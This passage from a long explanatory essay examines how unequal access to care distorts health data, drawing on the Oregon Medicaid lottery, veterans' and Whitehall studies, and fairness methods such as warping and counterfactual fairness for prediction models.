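In log hourly wages, φ was −0.41, γ was −0.30 and θ was −0.11. The remaining gap was −0.14, which implies that *r* was about 0.27. Equalising test scores alone would therefore have removed 66% of the gap, while equalising years of education would have removed only 27%. In a medical study, measuring treatment as "took an effective dose for a year" rather than "received a prescription" could change the answer just as much.

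Jackson and VanderWeele's method requires researchers to know only the effect of a factor that someone could change, such as schooling or treatment, so they don't have to treat race as a cause. Some object to treating race as a cause because nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, think it is still reasonable to ask what would have happened if a White person had been Black, but concede that it is hard to say what else about the person should change.

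Even when two groups are treated at the same rate, a gap in health can remain if one group's doctors are better at choosing whom to treat. Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points for half of the patients in each group and does nothing for the other half. Doctors treat 50 of every 100 patients in each group. Choosing the patients who will benefit prevents ten deaths, while choosing at random prevents five. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) argues that earlier methods all neglected this source of inequality.

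### An application to blood pressure

In *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*, Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026) partly address this with a version of the method that equalises treatment among patients with similar medical needs. Researchers must also state which differences they consider fair, or "allowable". Age and sex may be fair reasons for a difference in health, and current blood pressure is a fair reason for a difference in treatment. The researchers still use neighbourhood deprivation and type of insurance to estimate the effect of treatment, but don't accept them as reasons to treat people differently.

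The researchers applied it to 25,287 patients of Johns Hopkins Community Physicians, a US primary care network, between 2018 and 2022. All had diagnosed high blood pressure and a high reading at the visit when they entered the study. The researchers looked at whether doctors intensified treatment within two weeks by starting a drug, raising a dose or adding a new type of drug. They then checked each patient's blood pressure about six months later.

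Black patients were 1.9 percentage points less likely to have their treatment intensified than White patients with similar needs. Six months later, blood pressure was still too high in 53% of Black patients and 48% of White patients, a gap of 5.5 percentage points after adjustment for age and sex. With equal treatment, an estimated 53% of Black patients would still have had high blood pressure. Every version of the calculation gave a similar result.

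This is plausible. If intensifying treatment controlled blood pressure in a quarter of patients who would otherwise have stayed above the limit, 1.9 more intensifications per 100 patients would narrow the gap by only about half a percentage point.

Unequal care may still matter for blood pressure despite this result. To enter the study, patients needed a recorded diagnosis and at least two primary care visits with high readings in the previous year, so the study left out the people with the worst access. The researchers also treated current blood pressure and the number of drugs a patient already took as fair reasons for treatment decisions. That makes sense when a doctor is deciding what to prescribe today, but both may reflect years of undertreatment, which the analysis doesn't correct for.

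Another study found a larger role for treatment. *Racial disparities in treatment account for 20 percent of differences* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports on research by Valy Fontil and colleagues covering 16,114 adults with high blood pressure. Unequal treatment intensification was associated with more than 20% of the racial and ethnic differences in blood pressure control. The two studies covered different clinics and used different methods, so both findings could be right.

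Treatment gaps are also much larger for some other diseases. According to *Early-Stage Lung Cancer Treatment Disparities by Race Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, surgeons operated on 43.7% of Black patients and 53.1% of White patients with early-stage lung cancer between 2017 and 2019, after adjustment for factors including cancer stage and other illnesses. Closing this gap could have a much bigger effect on deaths, if surgery would help the additional patients as much as it helps those who already get it.

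Researchers also have to choose how to measure a change in a gap. Suppose a new programme lowers the death rates in the example from 12% and 18% to 6% and 10%. The difference between the groups falls from six percentage points to four, but the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.67. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* warns that common statistical methods emphasise one of the two measures, so researchers who use them are in effect choosing that measure.

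### When the treatment records are wrong

All these methods require data on who received treatment. Li, Daniel and Rachet (2016), in *How much do tumor stage and treatment explain socioeconomic inequalities*, show how much an error in these data can matter. They studied 36,793 women with breast cancer in northern England. Five-year survival from the cancer was 86% for women from the least deprived areas and 76% for those from the most deprived.

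Differences in surgery appeared to explain none of this gap in deaths between the most and least deprived women. But the surgery data came from the National Health Service and did not include operations in private hospitals, which local research had estimated at 3.6% of breast cancer surgery. The researchers therefore changed the records of 3.6% of patients from minor or no surgery to major surgery, and assumed that all of them came from the least deprived group. After this change, differences in surgery explained 30% to 40% of the gap.

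This was a severe test. If it changed 3.6% of all patients' records, it affected about 1,300 women, or a fifth of the least deprived group. The true effect of the missing operations was probably smaller. The result still means that the original finding of no effect is weak evidence, because of a gap in the better-served group's records.

The researchers also lacked reliable information on the women's other illnesses, which could affect both the choice of treatment and the chance of dying. They argued that including this information wouldn't change their main result, provided the records of cancer stage and treatment were correct.

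Some cancer studies combine the effects of unequal treatment and late diagnosis. *Identifying clinical and lifestyle factor mediators of the association between socioeconomic status* followed 1,038 Americans with colorectal cancer, most of them Black and with very low incomes. Stage at diagnosis and surgery together explained 33% of the link between income and death from the cancer. Stage depends partly on how soon doctors find the disease, so equal surgery alone might have removed much less than 33% of the link.

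### How large would a hidden difference have to be?

Researchers can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a factor missing from their data would have to be to change their conclusion. In simple cases, the error a hidden factor causes is its effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in its prevalence between the two groups of patients.

Suppose the records in the example left out severity. Severe disease raised the death rate by 30 percentage points, and it affected 50% of untreated patients but only 17% of treated ones. The difference between those shares is a third, so leaving out severity overstates the benefit of treatment by a third of 30 points, or 10 points. The true benefit is therefore 10 points, rather than the apparent 20.

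Researchers who don't know these quantities can try a range of values. For the worse-served group, the table varies the death rate that the 80 untreated patients would have had with treatment. It assumes that clinicians treat 60 of those 80, chosen at random, which raises the share of the group treated to 90%.

| Untreated patients' death rate if treated | Group's death rate under equal treatment | Deaths prevented |
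|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 15 |
| 10% | 12% | 12 |
| 20% | 15% | 6 |
| 30% | 18% | 0 |

All four rows fit the recorded totals equally well. If treatment does no harm on average, the group's death rate under equal treatment must be between 9% and 18%. To narrow that range, researchers need evidence about how sick the untreated patients were.

One common approach compares the hidden factor with factors that researchers measured. *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Heath Disparity Research* (2020) did this for a gap in heart health between Black women and White men. The researchers varied how strongly the hidden factor affected heart health and how much its prevalence differed between the two groups. The hidden factor would overturn their conclusion only if its prevalence differed more between the groups than that of any measured factor they used for comparison.

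Other results are less robust. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (Shen, Visoki and Barzilay, 2024) examines whether parental support could reduce the higher rate of suicidal thoughts among sexual minority youth. The estimated effect was small, and modest unmeasured differences between young people with and without that support could explain it.

Measured factors are a less reliable guide to the importance of unmeasured ones for people with poor access to care. If doctors never recorded how advanced their disease was, or never diagnosed their other illnesses, the missing information could matter more than anything in the data. A sensitivity analysis that assumes otherwise will make the result look more robust than it is. Researchers could reduce this risk by examining and interviewing a random sample of treated and untreated patients when treatment decisions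 are made, to measure directly how much the two groups differ.

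## Evidence from settings with more equal access

No dataset shows what people's health would be like in a society without health inequality. The nearest substitutes come from settings where one barrier to care was lower than usual. Oregon once allocated public health insurance by lottery, and some US states later expanded that insurance while others did not. US veterans, military families and residents of the United Kingdom use health systems that charge them little or nothing.

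### The Oregon lottery

In 2008 Oregon had a limited number of new places in a Medicaid programme for poor, uninsured adults. Almost 90,000 people joined a waiting list, and the state drew about 30,000 names at random. Those selected could apply, and the state enrolled applicants who met its conditions, such as an income below the federal poverty line. Because the draw was random, the people selected and those not selected were alike on average, even in characteristics that nobody had recorded. In ordinary medical records, treated and untreated patients may differ in such characteristics.

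*The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) compared 6,387 people in the Portland area who had won the chance to apply for Medicaid in a lottery with 5,842 who had not, about two years after the lottery. Interviewers measured everyone's blood pressure, took dried blood spots, recorded their medications and asked about diagnoses.

Many winners never enrolled. Winning raised a person's chance of having Medicaid by only 24.1 percentage points, so the researchers divided each difference between winners and losers by that figure:

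effect of Medicaid = (winners' average − losers' average) ÷ 0.241

This assumes that winning affected people only by getting them covered. The division also makes the margins of error about four times as wide. The table shows changes in percentage points, with margins of error in brackets.

| Condition | New diagnosis, losers | Change with Medicaid | Found by the study's own test, losers | Change with Medicaid |
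|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.1% | +3.8 (1.9 to 5.7) | 5.1% | −0.9 (−4.4 to 2.6) |
| High blood pressure | 5.6% | +1.8 (−1.9 to 5.4) | 16.3% | −1.3 (−7.2 to 4.5) |
| High cholesterol | 6.1% | +2.4 (−1.5 to 6.3) | 14.1% | −2.4 (−7.8 to 2.9) |
| Depression | 4.8% | +3.8 (0.2 to 7.5) | 30.0% | −9.2 (−16.7 to −1.6) |

Medicaid also raised the share of people taking diabetes drugs by 5.4 percentage points, from 6.4%. It had no clear effect on the use of drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol. Average systolic blood pressure was 0.5 mmHg lower with Medicaid and average HbA1c was 0.01 percentage points higher, but chance could explain both differences.

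### What the lottery says about diagnosis as a label

Among people who lost the Medicaid lottery, about 11 per 1,000 were diagnosed with diabetes. Medicaid coverage increased that rate by about 38 per 1,000 but did not clearly change the share of people with blood sugar in the diabetes range. A model trained on these diagnoses, with insurance as an input, would predict that insured people are several times as likely to develop diabetes.

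Insurance raised new diagnoses of depression by about 80%, while the share of people whose questionnaire answers suggested depression fell by about 30%. A model trained on diagnoses would predict a higher risk of depression for insured people, even though insurance lowered that risk.

The diagnoses came from participants' answers rather than medical records, and the researchers added the analysis of diagnoses after finalizing their original plan. The diabetes result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the depression result is less certain because the increase in diagnoses could have been close to zero.

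Blood tests are also an imperfect label, because treatment changes them. If a newly diagnosed patient takes her tablets and her HbA1c falls below the threshold, she no longer counts as having diabetes by that test. Baicker and colleagues cite trials in which diabetes drugs lowered HbA1c by about one percentage point. With 5.4 more people in every 100 taking them, the average would fall by only about 0.05 points, too little for the study to detect. The lack of a clear change in blood sugar is therefore weak evidence that treatment had no effect.

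The extra diagnoses show only part of what equal testing would have revealed, because newly insured people still had to see a doctor, and the doctor still had to order a test. The measurements give some evidence of what equal treatment would have changed, but people who gained coverage had it for an average of just 17 months.

Inoue, Athey and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous effects of Medicaid coverage on cardiovascular risk factors*, used machine learning to find people who had gained more than average, predicting each participant's benefit from characteristics recorded before the lottery. Among the 9,158 people predicted to benefit, Medicaid lowered systolic blood pressure by 5.0 mmHg, enough to reduce the risk of heart disease. This group's earlier medical charges averaged $290, compared with $2,114 for all participants, which suggests that coverage most helped people who had been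 getting little care.

The 5.0 mmHg figure is probably too high. Those 9,158 people were three quarters of the sample, and the average effect in the whole sample was a fall of 0.6 mmHg. For both figures to be right, Medicaid would have had to raise blood pressure by roughly 10 mmHg in the remaining quarter, and it is hard to see how. There was also no evidence that coverage increased prescriptions or doctor's visits more in the high-benefit group than in the whole sample.

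About 69% of participants were non-Hispanic White and 10% were Black, and all lived in or near a city. They had also signed up for the lottery, perhaps because they expected to need care. Baicker and colleagues add that the winners were a small share of Oregon's uninsured, so they put little strain on clinics. If a state covered everyone at once, patients might wait longer and gain less.

### States that expanded Medicaid

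From January 2014, the Affordable Care Act let states offer Medicaid to adults with incomes up to 138% of the poverty line. Quest Diagnostics' *Diabetes Diagnoses Surge in States that Expanded Medicaid* (2015) compares the 26 states and Washington, DC, that had agreed to expand Medicaid with the 24 states that had not. The medical laboratory company counted patients aged 19 to 64 with newly identified diabetes in the first halves of 2013 and 2014. Among Medicaid patients, the number rose by 23.2% in the expansion states and by 0.4% in the others.

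These figures are counts, not rates, and expansion put more people on Medicaid. The number of Medicaid patients with newly diagnosed diabetes would therefore have risen even if coverage had made nobody more likely to be diagnosed. Some of those patients would have had the same test even if they had remained uninsured.

The total for all patients avoids this problem because it does not depend on who paid. According to HealthDay's *Newly Identified Diabetes Up With Medicaid Expansion* (2015), it rose by only 1.6%, from 215,398 to 218,890, which is 3,492 more people. AJMC's *Medicaid Expansion Improved Diabetes Detection, Study Finds* (2015) reports that the number among Medicaid patients in expansion states rose from 14,625 to 18,020, an increase of 3,395. The two increases are nearly equal, as they would be if most of the added Medicaid cases were extra diagnoses. But the total also depends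 on how many tests doctors sent to Quest each year, so the match could be a coincidence.

Some of the "new" diabetes cases may have been old. A patient counted as new if she had an HbA1c above 6.4% or a diabetes code, and no diagnosis in the previous year. A patient who was diagnosed in 2009 and then went without care would have counted as new.

New patients in expansion states also had lower HbA1c than those in other states, which suggests that doctors were finding the disease earlier. The same label then covers milder disease in expansion states than elsewhere. A model trained on patients in non-expansion states could overestimate the risk of complications for patients in expansion states.

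The study provides evidence about equal testing only for people whose doctors used this company's laboratories. Insurance also does not guarantee a test. *Type 2 diabetes detection and management among insured adults* found that many insured Americans had undiagnosed diabetes.

### Deaths after people gain or lose coverage

Deaths are a better label than diagnoses for judging the effects of treatment, because they are recorded whether or not the person ever saw a doctor. NBER's *Medicaid’s Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (2025) summarises a study by Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer that followed 37.5 million low-income adults without disabilities, aged 19 to 59 in 2010, through government records up to 2022. Medicaid expansion raised enrolment by 12 percentage points and lowered mortality by 2.5%. If all the benefit went to the new enrollees, their risk of death fell by about 21% (2.5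 ÷ 0.12, the same calculation as in Oregon).

Wyse and Meyer estimated that enrolling every uninsured American in Medicaid would close 5% to 20% of the gap in mortality between the richest and poorest fifths of the population. Medicaid patients would still have more trouble finding a practice that accepts them, so the rest of the gap can't be attributed solely to the effects of poverty outside the clinic.

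By contrast, *Did Medicaid Expansion Improve Health?* (Sigaud and Bjoerkheim, 2024) used national survey data from 2011 to 2022 and concluded that expansion had a limited impact on health. Both results could be true if coverage prevents some deaths without much changing how the average person feels. Unlike Oregon's lottery, both studies compare states that chose whether to expand, so they rely on the assumption that health in the two groups of states would have followed similar trends without expansion.

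In May 2025, Tradeoffs' *New Studies Show How Cutting Medicaid Could Be Deadly* reported on Wyse and Meyer's work while Congress was considering major changes to Medicaid. Congress passed large cuts that July. Penn LDI's *Loss of Subsidized Drug Coverage and Mortality Following Medicaid Disenrollment* projects the possible effects of such changes from earlier cases in which low-income people on Medicare lost a prescription subsidy. It estimates 13.2 additional deaths a year for every 1,000 people affected. That figure would be far too high for working-age adults like those in Oregon, because Medicare patients are mostly older or disabled.

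Loss of coverage would probably distort medical data in the opposite way to the Oregon lottery. Doctors would diagnose fewer cases of diabetes and depression, even though at least as many people would have them. Deaths might also rise. A developer who compared records from before and after the losses could conclude that both diseases were becoming rarer but more deadly.

### Cancer in the veterans' and military systems

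The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) runs hospitals and clinics for more than nine million enrolled US veterans. It charges no premiums and little or nothing for treatment. It also helps some patients with transport and housing. Researchers often call it an equal-access system, though "more equal" would be more accurate.

*Racial disparities in colorectal cancer outcomes and access to care* (Riviere, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compared 24,375 veterans with 263,893 patients in a general US cancer registry. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare death rates over time. A ratio of 1.22 means that Black patients died at a 22% higher rate than White patients of the same sex and similar age, from the same region, with cancer at the same site and stage.

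| Age at diagnosis | General registry | Veterans' system |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 1.22 | 1.05 |
| Under 65 | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| 65 and over | 1.17 | 1.05 |

In the general registry, the gap was smaller among people old enough for Medicare, which starts at 65 for most Americans. Among veterans, who had access to the system at any age, the gap was the same before and after 65. This is good evidence that access contributes to the gap, because there is no obvious reason for a biological difference between the groups to shrink at 65 in the general registry but not among veterans.

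Black patients' median survival was 57 months in the registry and 65 months in the VHA, while White patients' median survival was 72 months in the registry and 69 months in the VHA. The gap was 11 months smaller in the VHA, but about three of those months came from White patients' shorter survival. A gap can therefore shrink partly because one group does worse. These medians are not adjusted for age or sex, and more than 95% of the veterans were men, so they do not show that the VHA treats White patients badly.

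*Equity and Cancer Survival Among Veterans Health Administration Patients* (Bullard, Tupper and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 cancer studies and found that Black veterans died at a slightly lower rate than other veterans (hazard ratio 0.93). Twenty of the studies were about prostate cancer, so the result is weak evidence about most other cancers. Bullard and colleagues also suggest that Black veterans who use the VHA may be unusually healthy or resilient compared with other Black Americans. If so, this selection would hide some of the effect of unequal care.

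Studies of survival start at diagnosis, so they leave out inequality that arises earlier. Yamoah, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Prostate Cancer Outcomes in the Veterans Affairs*, followed men from before diagnosis, using the records of 7.9 million veterans. After surgery or radiotherapy for cancer that had not yet spread, Black men were 11% less likely than similar White men to have it spread later. But Black men were nearly twice as likely to get prostate cancer, so high-risk cancer still spread after treatment at about twice the rate, in 19 of every 100,000 Black veterans compared with 9 of every 100,000 White veterans.

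Care was not fully equal either. Black men waited a median of 125 days for treatment, against 110 for White men. Among men who had neither surgery nor radiotherapy, including those whose doctors were only monitoring them, the cancer was 29% more likely to spread in Black men.

Breast cancer results from the Military Health System, which covers service members, their families and retirees, are harder to interpret. Hill, Durbha and colleagues (2025), in *Equal access, unequal outcomes?*, pooled six studies and found that Black women had 1.20 times White women's odds of death. The three studies that compared the two groups directly found no statistically significant difference after adjusting for age, tumour characteristics and, in some cases, treatment. In the one with the largest gap, adjustment lowered the hazard ratio from 1.53 to 1.21, with a confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.52, which is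 compatible with either no difference or a large one.

Adjustment can also remove the inequality that researchers are looking for. If doctors find Black women's tumours later, comparing only women with tumours at the same stage leaves out the harm from the delay. The same applies to the colorectal study, in which 23.0% of Black veterans and 19.6% of White veterans had cancer that had already spread to distant organs at diagnosis.

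Both military groups may still have benefited from the system. One study that Hill and colleagues reviewed matched military patients with similar women in the general population. The death rate was 37% lower for Black military patients than for their civilian counterparts, and 22% lower for White military patients. Better access could explain this, but so could steadier incomes and the health standards people must meet to join the armed forces.

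*Neighborhood Deprivation, Race and Ethnicity, and Prostate Cancer Outcomes* compared veterans in Los Angeles who used the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) with non-veterans from the same neighbourhoods who used other health systems. Men in poorer neighbourhoods had higher death rates if they used other systems, but not if they used the VHA. Racial gaps also appeared only outside the VHA, but for deaths from prostate cancer itself, the study could not establish that the two systems differed.

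These comparisons mostly help estimate what equal treatment would change after diagnosis. The racial gap in overall health persists even where access is more equal. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Mortality Across the Veterans Health Administration* found that Black men who used the VHA still had higher mortality than White men, including from heart disease and cancer, though the differences were smaller than in the general population.

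### British civil servants with the same health service

The Whitehall studies followed people who had steady jobs and free healthcare through the National Health Service (NHS), which is funded by taxes and open to every legal resident. The first study included 17,530 male civil servants. None was destitute, but the lower a man's job grade, the more likely he was to have heart disease (Brunner, 2007, *Biology and Health Inequality*).

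Whitehall II began in 1985 with 6,895 men and 3,413 women aged 35 to 55. Researchers have invited them to a clinical examination every four or five years (*Contribution of smoking towards the association between socioeconomic position and dementia*). Because participants in every job grade get the same examination, the differences it finds between grades can't come from doctors testing junior staff less often. The study also links participants to their NHS records. *Validity of Cardiovascular Disease Event Ascertainment Using Linkage to UK Hospital Records* used that link to check hospital data on heart disease against the study's own findings.

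*Patterns of mortality by occupation in the UK, 1991–2011* found that, across the whole workforce, death rates were more than three times as high in the occupations with the highest mortality as in those with the lowest. Part of this difference may arise because illness pushes people out of well-paid work, rather than because badly paid work makes them ill.

Whitehall comes closest to showing what people's health would have been without the injustice, but it can't settle the question. Shared access to the NHS did not remove the social gradient, so insurance alone would be unlikely to remove it elsewhere. Working conditions and low status need not account for all of the remaining gradient, since junior staff may also have smoked more, had poorer childhoods or received worse treatment from the same health service. In *Equity in healthcare for coronary heart disease, Wales (UK) 2004–2010*, King,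 Lacey and colleagues (2017) investigated unequal treatment within the NHS as a possible cause of the social gradient in heart deaths.

The participants were London office workers, and the first study had no women. Because the studies included no unemployed people, no manual workers and no one too ill to hold a job, the gradient among civil servants is probably smaller than the national one. The health of senior civil servants is a useful standard for what is achievable, in Whitehead and Dahlgren's sense, but a fairer society might produce better health.

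### Applying a result to other people

A result from one population can sometimes be recalculated for another. Researchers estimate the effect for each kind of person in the study, then weight the effects by how common each kind is in the new population:

effect in new population = Σ (effect for each kind of person × that kind's share of the new population)

Suppose insurance leads to four extra diabetes diagnoses per 100 people who had no regular doctor, and one extra diagnosis per 100 people who already had a regular doctor. In a study where half the participants had no regular doctor, the average would be 2.5 extra diagnoses per 100 people. In a county where 80% of people have no regular doctor, it would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 per 100.

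Reweighting a study's results to represent another population works only if the study included every kind of person in that population and the effect for each kind is the same in both places. The VHA's colorectal results can't be reliably reweighted to represent American women because the sample included only about 800 women. Reweighting the results of Oregon's lottery also can't show what happens when everyone gains coverage at once and clinics fill up, because the lottery never created those conditions.

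Applying a prediction model to a different health system is harder than applying an average. A developer might train a model on veterans' records because veterans had more equal access to care. If the model were then used in a system where patients pay for tests, it would not have learned that a missing result may mean the patient couldn't afford the test. It would also underestimate the risk of patients who get worse care, as would any model trained where most patients get effective treatment.

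### Collecting data on purpose

Health systems can get better records without a lottery or a change in the law by testing a random sample of people, recruiting those whom studies usually miss, and asking patients about their health and the care they went without. Each method fills a different gap. UK Biobank's blood tests found disease that had no diagnosis in the records, while the All of Us survey found diagnoses that patients knew about but their records lacked.

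Cost limits what researchers can learn from a random sample. If 5% of a group have an undiagnosed disease, researchers need to test about 1,800 of its members to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. Testing that many people is feasible for diabetes, but for a disease that affects one person in 1,000, it would find only about two cases. Travel and staff add to the expense. Baicker and colleagues confined their interviews to the Portland area for practical reasons, so their results don't cover rural Oregon, where distance may be a bigger barrier than insurance.

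People also have to agree to take part. Participants in the Oregon study gave written consent, and its effective response rate was 73%. Whitehall II's response rate was also 73%. These are good rates, but the people who refuse may be the ones whose data matter most. At this response rate, if 10% of participants and 20% of those who declined have a disease, the true rate is 12.7%, which researchers could not discover from the participants' results alone. People who avoid clinics because they distrust them may well avoid studies for the same reason.

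Recruitment therefore has to start with the people earlier studies left out. In 2006, *Exclusion and Inclusion of Nonwhite Ethnic Minority Groups* examined 72 heart studies in North America and Europe. No major European study had by then focused on ethnic differences, and researchers already knew that risk models developed on White Europeans were unreliable for ethnic minorities. The study behind the colorectal cancer model described earlier did better by recruiting mainly at community health centres, though this would still miss people who never visit one.

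Researchers who find a disease also have a duty to the person who has it. If they tell a woman she has diabetes but she can't afford treatment, they have improved their data without helping her much, and have given her neighbours little reason to volunteer. If they arrange treatment, her later health will no longer show what happens to people who go without it, but that loss is worth accepting to treat participants fairly.

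Deliberate testing can come close to showing what equal testing would have revealed, but it can't undo earlier harm. Finding the warehouse worker's diabetes after she lost her foot would only have corrected her record. Testing people like her now, and treating those who are ill, could prevent some of the same harm, and their records would eventually show how diabetes progresses when doctors find it early.

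## Should a model predict for a world without the injustice?

In the earlier example, 36 of the 1,000 people in the worse-served group died of a disease that clinicians always detected. Equal treatment would have lowered the number to 24, and decent housing and safe work would have lowered it further, to 18. Researchers who knew all three figures exactly would still have to choose which one a model should predict. More data can't settle that choice, because it depends on how people will use the prediction and on who should bear the burden of past injustice.

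Some philosophers and computer scientists think models should describe the world as it is, and people should correct injustice when they act on the predictions. Others want to correct the data or the predictions. Most of their examples come from courts, banks and universities, and some of the arguments apply to medicine better than others.

### Accurate predictions and fair rules

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) separates predicting something about a person from deciding how much help she gets. In its example, a job centre has too few training places and predicts who will still be unemployed in six months. Suppose employers discriminate against women, so that women stay unemployed longer than men with the same experience and education. If developers force the model to give men and women equal predictions, those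 predictions will hide the women's greater need, and the women will get no extra places. With accurate predictions, the job centre can give them more places.

The rule for sharing out help can come from several theories of justice. A sufficiency rule aims to bring everyone up to a minimum, while a priority rule gives more weight to helping people the worse off they are. Both rules need an accurate prediction of how badly off a person is, whatever the cause. Kuppler and colleagues accept that equal predictions can make sense when people have to deserve a benefit, since nobody should lose it through bad luck, but patients don't have to deserve extra nursing.

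On this view, developers are responsible for removing statistical bias, so they should correct for missing diagnoses. They should not adjust the worse-served group's 18% death rate, because societal bias is the responsibility of whoever writes the rule.

This works only if someone writes a fair rule. Kuppler and colleagues refer to a "(hopefully) benevolent decision-maker", but an insurer might use the same accurate prediction to avoid the patient. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, agree that a prediction can't be unfair until someone acts on it. But they note that a model's builders and users often work in different departments or companies, and argue that the builders are responsible for giving users the information they need to act fairly. A hospital that buys a model predicting an 18% risk can't tell that undertreatment caused a third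 of the deaths unless the developers say so.

More than one prediction can also be accurate, because the 18% holds only while clinicians treat 60% of the group. Even developers who care only about accuracy have to state what treatment they are assuming.

### Moving the data into a fairer world

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, start from Aristotle's principle that justice means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Society has to decide which differences between people matter for a given decision. Bothmann and colleagues argue that when a society protects an attribute such as ethnicity, it can also choose to take responsibility for the effects of that attribute, such as worse schooling. Decisions should then depend on a person's risk in a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, where ethnicity has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome.

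Nobody has data from that world, so they approximate it by transforming real data, which they call warping:

1. Choose the protected attributes and draw a diagram of everything they affect.
2. Take the first affected variable, such as a defendant's number of earlier offences. Find each person's rank among people of the same age and sex in their own group.
3. Replace the person's value with the value at the same rank in the reference group. Someone at the 5th percentile of one group gets the value at the 5th percentile of the other.
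4. Do the same for each later variable in the diagram, and finally for the outcome.
5. Train and test the model on the transformed data, and transform each new person's details before making a prediction.

They illustrated the method with records of US defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Non-White defendants' predicted risk fell by an average of 9.2 percentage points, while White defendants' hardly changed. For one 63-year-old man, warping reduced 23 earlier offences to 15 and his predicted risk from 83% to 30%. In the original model, eight fewer offences would have lowered his risk only to about 60%. The rest of the fall came from retraining, which cut the weight on earlier offences by two thirds. Warping can therefore change what the model learns as well as the data about each person.

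*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) tested warping on simulated credit applications, for which the researchers knew the outcomes in the fair world. When they pushed an ordinary model towards equal predictions for two groups, it became less accurate about real outcomes but more accurate about fair-world ones. They found the same pattern with warped data as with the true fair-world data.

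They then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. A model trained and tested on the warped data came within 2.5 percentage points of equality on four fairness measures that usually conflict. Its AUC was 0.713, compared with 0.716 for one that used the original data. But nobody knows which mortgages lenders would have approved in a fair world, so the researchers had to test the model against outcomes that warping had produced. The kidney disease model had the same weakness, because its developers checked it against diagnoses they had filled in. Leininger and colleagues also assume that the differences between groups come entirely from discrimination and faulty data.

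Warping a patient's inputs can be dangerous. Suppose a woman's systolic blood pressure is 160 mmHg, which is the 80th percentile in the worse-served group, and the 80th percentile in the better-served group is 148. Warping would replace her 160 with 148, but her actual blood pressure would still be 160, and a doctor choosing a drug needs to know that. The method is better suited to decisions about merit, where someone's rank among people with similar disadvantages may be a better measure of ability than a raw score.

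### The same prediction for a counterfactual person

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare two versions of one person instead of transforming a whole dataset. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. With *A* for the protected attribute, *X* for the other inputs, *U* for background factors that *A* does not affect and *Ŷ* for the prediction, the definition requires

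P(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*a*</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*a*′</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every possible prediction *y* and every other group *a*′. Developers who have a causal model can calculate the right-hand side in three steps. They infer the person's background factors from her record, change her group from *a* to *a*′, and work out what her other inputs and the prediction would then have been.

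In an example from "Counterfactual Fairness", aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge the group's members, even if it never asks about race. A counterfactually fair insurer would estimate aggressiveness after allowing for the group's preference for red cars.

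The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only inputs that the protected attribute does not affect. A medical model would have few inputs left, because unequal access affects diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and often blood pressure itself. Developers can instead assume a hidden factor and infer it. Kusner and colleagues did this for 21,790 US law students, treating "knowledge" as a hidden cause of their test scores and grades. Their model's typical error in predicting first-year grades was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex. They acknowledge that even experiments on every variable could not confirm all the assumptions behind such a model.

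Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) adapted the idea for hospitals in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*. Requiring a patient's prediction to be the same in either group, regardless of outcome, could hide a real difference in risk, so they required it only when the patient's outcome would also have been the same. In the example, undertreatment caused 12 of the worse-served group's 36 deaths. If group membership matters only through undertreatment, those 12 people would have lived had they belonged to the better-served group. The rule therefore lets a model give them a higher risk than their counterfactual selves, which the original definition forbids.

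Pfohl and colleagues took the records of 129,633 patients at Stanford's hospital and used a neural network to generate a version of each patient with a different race, sex or age. They penalised the prediction model for treating the two versions differently when the outcome was the same. For race and ethnicity, accuracy, measured by AUC, fell only from 0.851 to about 0.844 for predicting a stay of at least a week, but for predicting death in hospital it fell from 0.893 to 0.80 under the strongest penalties. The AUC for death was already down to 0.859 with no penalty, so training partly on generated patients probably caused some of the loss.

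The network's counterfactual patients may also be wrong. Many causal models could produce the same hospital records, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that a prediction model could pass their test and still be unfair. They set aside the possibility that past discrimination had distorted the label. For example, a long stay may reflect how long staff took to arrange care at home as well as how ill the patient was.

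### Is the real risk a reason to refuse someone?

Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, defended counterfactual fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024). He writes that people have to decide which attributes to protect, because that is a value judgement the definition doesn't supply. He also discusses a criticism he considers better than the technical ones. Suppose a business owner belongs to an ethnic group that faces prejudice where she plans to trade. A counterfactually fair score ignores this disadvantage, but she is still more likely to default, so the loan may not help her.

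Silva replies that someone at higher risk of failure isn't bound to fail. A bank could use ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases and counterfactually fair ones to rank the rest. Society could also share the cost of failure, for example through a transfer scheme for struggling students or public funds that cover part of a bad loan.

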